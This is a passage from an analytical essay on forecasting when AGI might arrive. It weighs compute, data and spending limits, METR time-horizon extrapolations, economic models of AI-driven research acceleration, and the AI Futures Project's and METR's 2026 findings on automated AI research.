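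The supply of chips also looks manageable. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 300 million in 2028, which leaves room for a training run using 100 million, the study's central estimate.

The data limit is harder to judge, as the wide range in the table indicates. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that text may already be too scarce for training with the computing power of 2026. It also forecasts that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of those in use when it appeared.

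Companies have partly avoided this problem through reinforcement learning. They give a model a problem with an answer that a program can check, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. The correct solutions then serve as new training data. This became important just as larger models trained mainly on text seemed to stop bringing worthwhile gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines in late 2024 about the death of scaling, followed by a disappointing reception for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The longest tasks that AI could do got much longer over the following year, so the headlines were wrong about AI progress as a whole, though they may have been right that adding more text and a bigger network was no longer the best use of a company's computing power.

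### The limit on money

Money now looks like the tightest constraint. *The AI Power Surge*, an earlier study from the Washington research institute CSIS, put cumulative spending by 2030 at $2.35 trillion in its most aggressive scenario. In June 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet alone would spend $5.3 trillion, more than twice as much, according to investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026).

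Vanguard puts spending at $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, and the analysts' consensus is $1.1 to $1.2 trillion for every year from 2027 to 2030. If that is right, spending will stop growing in about 2028. However, analysts' past forecasts have been much too low. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that companies' spending plans rose by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026, and that one technology chief executive has mentioned $4 trillion for 2030.

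Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, compares the consensus forecast for AI spending with earlier booms. The forecast is about 3 percent of American GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2 percent in 2000 and then collapsed, while housing reached 6.6 percent in 2005. AI spending could therefore perhaps double again without exceeding housing's 2005 share of GDP, but it can't keep doubling.

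Large projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) points out that a company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, while a data centre takes one or two years and a new chip factory four or five. Investors usually want to see a return before they pay for the next tenfold increase, and each increase adds about a year to their wait. OpenAI's computing stock was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars in about 2030. With the delays, Epoch AI expected this in about 2035.

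That estimate is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so most of the five-year delay comes from assuming that the waits add up. The slowdown also did not appear in 2026, when investors paid for much larger projects without waiting for proof of returns. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

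Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* revised the whole analysis in September 2025 and again found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030. The main risks it named were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI. According to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Google DeepMind commissioned the report. The company might benefit from a forecast of continued growth, but the earlier study had reached much the same conclusion.

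The latest revision is Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). It found that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so for a while they can grow by taking a larger share. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year and passes 80 percent within five years, in about 2030 or 2031. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI found in October for new chips, their share passes 80 percent within three years.

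After that, the leading companies can expand their compute only as fast as chip production grows. To keep quadrupling it, they would need world spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7 percent of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies could keep adding chips at a constant rate and improving their models with the chips they have.

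### Why this means "by about 2030 or much later"

If spending levels off, a company's computing power can grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper, perhaps 1.4-fold a year. A 10,000-fold increase takes under seven years if computing power grows fourfold a year, but 27 years at 1.4-fold.

Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute brings a 20 percent chance of AGI, if it has not already arrived. Suppose also that compute grows fourfold a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and 1.4-fold a year after that.

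| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 42% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 9% | 2% |
| 2036–2040 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 1% |
| After 2050, or never | 30% | |

The year 2030 gets only about 8 percent of the probability, less than any of the three years before it. The median date is late 2035, although few of the likely outcomes are close to it. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the median moves to 2052.

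Summarising this as "AGI by 2030" leaves out more than half of the probability. If 2030 passes without AGI, the median would move by more than the few years it moved on Legg's curve when 2025 passed. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so another increase like that of the six or so years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If AI has not reached the crucial abilities by then, the post says, they are "possibly decades" away.

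The drop after 2030 looks sudden partly because the example is simple. Real spending would probably slow over several years, and the companies would still have an enormous stock of chips for experiments. The drop also disappears if AI takes over enough of the research to keep progress going. Most importantly, the argument assumes that a breakthrough depends on compute. If the missing piece is an idea that a small team could test on today's machines, the chance of finding it in any given year depends little on how fast data centres grow.

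The growth rates also don't show how close the next models will come to AGI. The 20 percent chance per tenfold increase is made up, and changing it to 5 percent would lower the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 42 percent to about 12. The argument gives a good reason to expect more progress before 2030 than in the years just after, but a forecaster needs other evidence to estimate how much more.

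### METR's time horizons

The most popular evidence of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measure tasks by how long they take people:

1. Collect tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours.
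2. Time skilled people on them, or estimate the time where nobody has done the task.
3. Have an AI system try each task several times, with access to a computer, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve of success against the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was close to this ratio, with horizons of about an hour at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent.

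A horizon of 12 hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The system itself may finish such a task in one hour.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates that focus on recent models put the doubling time at about four months. To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to choose a horizon that would matter. A common choice is a working year of 2,000 hours, because a system that can complete projects of that length could do much of an employee's work without close supervision.

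Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about 7.4 more doublings (log₂(2,000/12)), or about 30 months at four months per doubling and 52 months at seven. At 80 percent success, the starting point is 3.1 hours in May 2026, which leaves 9.3 doublings. The table also gives dates for a project of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Starting point | Project length | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
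|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | One month | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | One year | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% (May 2026) | One month | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% (May 2026) | One year | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

Errors in the starting point change these dates fairly little, for the same reason as with Moravec's dates. If the true horizon is half as long, the date moves later by one doubling time, which is four to seven months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling.

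The doubling time probably also depends on how fast inputs grow. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and that compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year after 2030. A doubling that used to take seven months would then take about 29 months. The slowest path in the table would finish in early 2034 instead of late 2031, while the paths that finish before 2030 wouldn't change. The extrapolation therefore doesn't independently support a date after 2030.

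### Too few long tasks

METR's tests include few tasks that would take a person several days and none that would take a year. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 were estimated to take eight hours or more. If a system succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, its measured horizon depends on its results on those few long ones, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best systems had reached that range by May 2026, so the tests can't show whether the 50 percent trend has continued since.

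Defenders of the extrapolation can use the 80 percent horizon, because 3.1 hours is well within the range METR can measure. That gives a better starting point, but everything between 3.1 and 2,000 hours is still a guess.

They also give a reason to expect the trend to continue. People complete long projects by dividing them into short steps, and a small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 percent raises the success rate of a 20-step project from 12 to 82 percent. A system that could notice and fix its own mistakes would do better still.

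On the other hand, a year-long project may require more than a series of short tasks. An employee who has spent months on a project knows things they may never have written down, such as why a colleague rejected an obvious solution. Tests that take a day or less require little of this knowledge.

### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most of them have answers that a program can score. Much real work has neither. A software engineer has to find out what to build, persuade colleagues and understand old code. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55 percent as long, so the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much done.

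Kwa and colleagues anticipated the problem and rated how messy their tasks were. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but had improved at about the same rate on those as on the others. However, even the messier tasks had to be clean enough to put in a test.

Results from 2026 support both parts of this finding, that AI is worse at untidy work and that it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video editing and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Some of the gain may come from the software around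 the models, which the testers also improved. Claude Fable 5 still fails on 84 percent of the projects, so it is far from doing an employee's work for a year.

Employers care about a different standard again, whether AI can do an employee's work well enough. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a researcher who gave AI agents three tasks from his own organisation, partly because the existing benchmarks all seemed to share the same weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a larger test from November 2026, in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from the organisation. None met its standard for an employee, although those two models had the highest scores on its index of general AI capabilities.

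The dates in the table are therefore best read as dates for well-specified work that someone can check. They are probably too early for ordinary jobs, but tests like the Remote Labor Index don't yet have a long enough record to estimate by how much.

### Whether current methods are enough

Many researchers doubt that more computing will produce AGI with present methods. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

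Critics disagree about what current AI lacks. LeCun thinks that a system has to learn how the physical world works, mainly by watching it, and that it cannot learn this by predicting text. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because networks alone make unpredictable mistakes on unfamiliar problems. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, is less pessimistic about the general approach. He said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away because AI agents still lacked several abilities, including continual learning, the ability to remember and build on what they learn as they work.

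Specific claims about what language models can never do have a poor record. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explained that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. GPT-4 gave the right answer within about a year.

Unfamiliar problems were a better example of a weakness, but AI has improved at those too. In early 2025 GPT-4.5 scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find manageable. ARC Prize then made a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trial and error. The best score was about 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026, but in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software. This is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can only repeat patterns from their training.

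It is weaker evidence about continual learning. A system can learn a game's rules while it plays and record them in its working notes, but a new employee keeps learning for months, and what they learn changes how they approach later tasks. Hassabis still listed continual learning among the missing abilities in April 2026, and the failures on Epoch's own work are at least consistent with his view.

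The AAAI survey is hard to check against such results, because what counts as "current approaches" changes. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning was new in late 2024 and standard a year later. A respondent who said that scaling alone was unlikely to work might have thought AGI needed one more idea of that size and still expected it by 2030, or might have thought it needed a discovery as fundamental as neural networks.

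Defenders of the 2030 date reply that useful new ideas have appeared every year or two, and that researchers find them faster when they have more computing power for experiments. This argument is reasonable for improvements like reinforcement learning, but it is no better than Moravec's chart of chip prices for predicting when a fundamental discovery will come.

Karpathy's date of about 2035 falls in a period that gets very little probability in the argument from inputs. He expects researchers to spend the years until then fixing one weakness after another, with no single breakthrough. If he is right about the remaining work, the end of rapid growth in computing power would slow it, but the chance of AGI would not have to fall sharply after 2030.

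## Could AI that does AI research bring the date forward?

The argument from computing power, that progress will slow after about 2030, assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did it instead, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a program, and progress might speed up when it would otherwise slow. Economists have expressed this idea, which goes back to Good's 1965 argument, as an equation that researchers can compare with data.

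### The feedback equation

The equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the quality of the software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given number of chips.
- *R* is the research effort that goes into improving the software.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. The true value is probably lower, because people working in parallel often repeat each other's work.
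- β (beta) describes how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers could make only once.
- *k* is a constant that sets the time scale.

With human researchers, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *R* rises in step with *A*, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a growth rate of *k* × *A*^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

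The size of the difference matters a great deal. In this table the first doubling of *A* always takes one year:

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years | No limit |
| 0 | The same | 10 years | No limit |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | Less than 7.7 years |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | Less than 3.4 years |

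With a difference of 0.2, the doublings take 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … years, never totalling more than about 7.7 years. Yudkowsky's early forecast, in which every round of progress took half as long as the last, corresponds to a difference of 1. He assumed that extra effort counts in full and that ideas never get harder to find.

No real program can become infinitely good, so the last column describes only the mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such growth requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. In AI, a trip round the loop usually includes training a new model, which can take months. If a doubling could never take less than one month, growth in the bottom row would stop accelerating after eight doublings, a little over three years in. The software would still improve about 4,000-fold every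 year after that, so Ord's point rules out infinite growth but not an intelligence explosion.

### Is λ larger than β?

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio from a period when growth was steady. In such a period, the increase in effort just makes up for the increasing difficulty. This means that λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, and therefore:

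λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

An explosion requires a ratio above 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that research effort (staff and computing for experiments) has roughly tripled each year. They also use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. These figures give a ratio of ln 3/ln 3, or 1, the boundary between the two outcomes.

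However, they list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and these give very different ratios:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Ratio if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | The main stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5× | The main stage of training, the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3× | The main stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | All stages of development | 1.1 |
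| 10× | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the equation is also incomplete because it treats research effort as a single quantity. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip produces on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

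AI capability and efficiency both have to improve. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises total research output only about sixfold in Tadepalli's model, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if capability improves and efficiency doesn't, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks and soon gains little.

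Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own ratio, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated the capability ratio from METR's time horizons and took the efficiency figures from earlier studies. The capability ratio was 3.45 (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency ratio was 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happened in 49 percent of simulations that drew values from the uncertainty ranges. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

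The uncertainty looks even larger when converted into years. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the whole series of doublings takes about 23 years at an efficiency ratio of 1.07 and three years at 2.52. At 0.45, every doubling takes more than twice as long as the one before, and progress soon almost stops. A central estimate just above 1 is therefore poor evidence for a sudden explosion, even if it is correct.

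### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out the main objection to a software explosion, which is that a shortage of chips would slow the research. AI researchers find most improvements through experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers sharing the chips of one present-day laboratory would spend most of their time waiting. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments.

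If labour and experiments count equally, the objection means that λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1. *R* is then the square root of the product of labour and computing, so doubling the AI labour on the same chips raises *R* by only 41 percent. Only the highest estimate in the table above exceeds 2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and computing as prices changed. Its two models gave opposite results. In the main model, labour and computing are good substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for missing chips. The other model accounts for the fact that an experiment at the scale of the largest AI models needs more computing every year. In that model, labour and computing are strong complements, meaning that extra researchers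 achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments are enough. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one, better researchers can make much more progress with the same chips. They can also choose experiments more carefully, and more efficient software reduces the computing that many experiments need. But some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. If most future improvements are like that, software progress would stall when growth in computing stalls. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they expected computing to keep growing. They might look for other kinds if it stopped.

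Computing power will grow too, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This is already happening. The loop through revenue is slower than the one through software because chips and data centres take time to build. It would also run into the limits on spending described earlier.

Alternatively, AI might speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process is only about twice as efficient, and improving the same step further would barely help. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to do best at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster. An acceleration might therefore produce systems that are superb at mathematics and programming but not much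 better at the untidy work in most jobs.

### How AI 2027 turned the loop into dates

The best-known attempt to put dates on the feedback loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might automate the work of an AI company. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI learns to write software without human help during 2027, then speeds up AI research until it is far better than people at nearly everything later that year. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

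The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). They did not calculate the date by running the loop from beginning to end. By publication, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. They added a note about this in November 2025 because readers kept taking 2027 for the date by which they thought AGI would probably exist.

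The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later built a model that does include the loop. In outline, it works like this:

1. Estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.
2. Extend the growth of computing and algorithms towards that level.
3. As AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, raise the rate at which the algorithms improve. This is where the feedback loop comes in.
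4. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and count how often each milestone arrives in each year.

The first step is the hardest to forecast. The original model used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough for AI to reach that step. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies' revenue. They prefer the other, which uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

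A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would be enough for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

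His estimate of the present speed-up is a guess based on conflicting evidence. The same calculation would give May 2029 if AI made programmers only 20 percent faster, and September 2027 if it made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported. The rate of doubling is just as uncertain, because it also comes partly from those staff surveys.

The group's medians for an automated coder have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's was late 2029, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change as a delay to the "doom timeline". By April 2026 it had moved forward again, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August figures come with a range that has an 80 percent chance of containing the date:

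| Forecaster | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 | 80% range in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The model then relied on METR's horizons, so the shorter doubling times in recent data led directly to earlier forecast dates. In August the new methods changed the forecasts only slightly, and the group was somewhat reassured that all three gave similar dates. The group also corrected the model to include the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very fast explosion less likely.

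All these dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. A pause by a company or a government would make them later. The three forecasters also disagree widely about how late an automated coder could arrive. Lifland thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gives the same chance to it arriving after April 2030.

### How much AI research does AI do already?

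The loop will affect dates before 2030 only if AI is already doing a useful share of AI research, or soon will be. Companies produce most of the evidence on this and choose what to publish. The most important figures from 2026 are:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as judges |
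| Code added to Anthropic's software that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May | Anthropic |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions in which the AI did better than a human researcher | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used for AI coding inside the company | Up 100-fold in the six months to July | OpenAI |
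| Increase in staff productivity | 4-fold in April, about 12-fold in October | Anthropic's employees, about themselves |
| Increase in programmers' speed in a trial | 4% to 20% | METR |

The first row is closest to what the equation requires, but it depends on how "leading" a piece of work is defined and on a company's AI rating its own contribution. Lines of code are a worse measure. Programmers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially when code takes almost no effort to write with AI.

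Staff surveys have problems besides exaggeration. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company framed them. METR thinks the gain of 4 to 20 percent in its own trial is too low, because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. The true figure is probably between those from the trial and the surveys, which is a very wide range.

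Cunningham and colleagues used one of these self-reports to check whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more computing or algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. With a λ/β ratio of 1, each point must therefore increase research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to continue by itself.

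Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Claude model when Anthropic released its first coding agent in early 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as staff reported, each point added about 9 percent. That is below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

The conclusion depends on the ratio and on the productivity gain the staff reported, and both are uncertain enough to reverse it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate above, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be more than enough. If the staff exaggerated and productivity only doubled, each point added about 4 percent, which is below even the lower threshold.

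OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have an autonomous "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028 (Lermen 2026). In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern stage by its own measurements. It meant a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to study. The system needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

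In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. But the results show that a company could automate nearly all of its coding and still need people to decide what counts as a good result.

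The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that any acceleration should already have appeared in the results. He found that OpenAI's scores on real research tasks were flat. The scores of public models also partly support his argument. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, hardly faster than the 14 points a year since September 2024.

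### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A company's public models can be months behind its internal ones. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

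METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs that it would soon make important contributions by itself.

Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its own recent estimates were lower, at 1.7 times the old rate for the release of Claude Haiku 5.5, but they excluded the newest internal models. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

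If this pace applied to AI as a whole and lasted, it would bring the dates forward even without the further acceleration of an intelligence explosion. Progress that would otherwise have taken from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 would take about two years instead of four, and arrive in early 2029.

The finding is tentative for several reasons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible, and that the 80 percent share is very uncertain. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, the kind where Cunningham and colleagues expected AI research to advance fastest. The comparison years may also have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to the twelvefold productivity gain that employees reported, because the figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and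 a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap". He may be right, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models.

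The missing evidence matters most for predicting future progress. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Even complete data might not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, points out that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same early speed-up can fit both views. A doubling of pace could be the start of an explosion, or a temporary gain in the parts of research that AI does well.

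### The dates after METR's report

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", a later milestone than the automated coder. An AI company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the best ones and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

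METR's report was the largest single reason. The group calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which is roughly what one gets by attributing 80 percent of the extra speed to AI. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though in August the group had judged that reality was moving only 70 to 90 percent as fast. Its methods now gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

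| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in productivity per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

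The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods extend less than two years of data from one company, and several use self-reported figures from the company or its employees. If those figures are too high, the methods that use them will share the error.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group responded by keeping only the runs in which the speed-up happened, which tend to be the fastest ones. But a surprise that large could mean that the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, in which case the remaining runs are not a reliable guide to 2027. The group considered several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

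The effect on forecasts depends on where in METR's range the true figure lies. If Anthropic is moving at 1.3 times its old pace, the low end of the range, and 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, then AI has sped up its work by a factor of about 1.2. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A result at the low end would therefore have surprised few people and changed few forecasts.

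A more cautious paper by 22 researchers, published in September before METR's report, described some tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*. That is a lower bar than a superhuman researcher, and the date is later, though still well before the end of 2030.

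## Will companies, governments or the wider economy hold it back?

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much. Most forecasts of rapid change by about 2030 also need hesitant customers, employers and regulators not to slow it by accident. The argument that institutions won't get in the way has five steps:

1. A few companies are enough. Most firms and public bodies could ignore AI without delaying the first very capable system.
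2. These companies can use AI in their own research, so they don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.
3. If one company holds back, a rival overtakes it.
4. In the rest of the economy, new firms that use AI well replace older firms that don't.
5. Companies release new models faster than governments write rules for them.

### Can a few companies do it alone?

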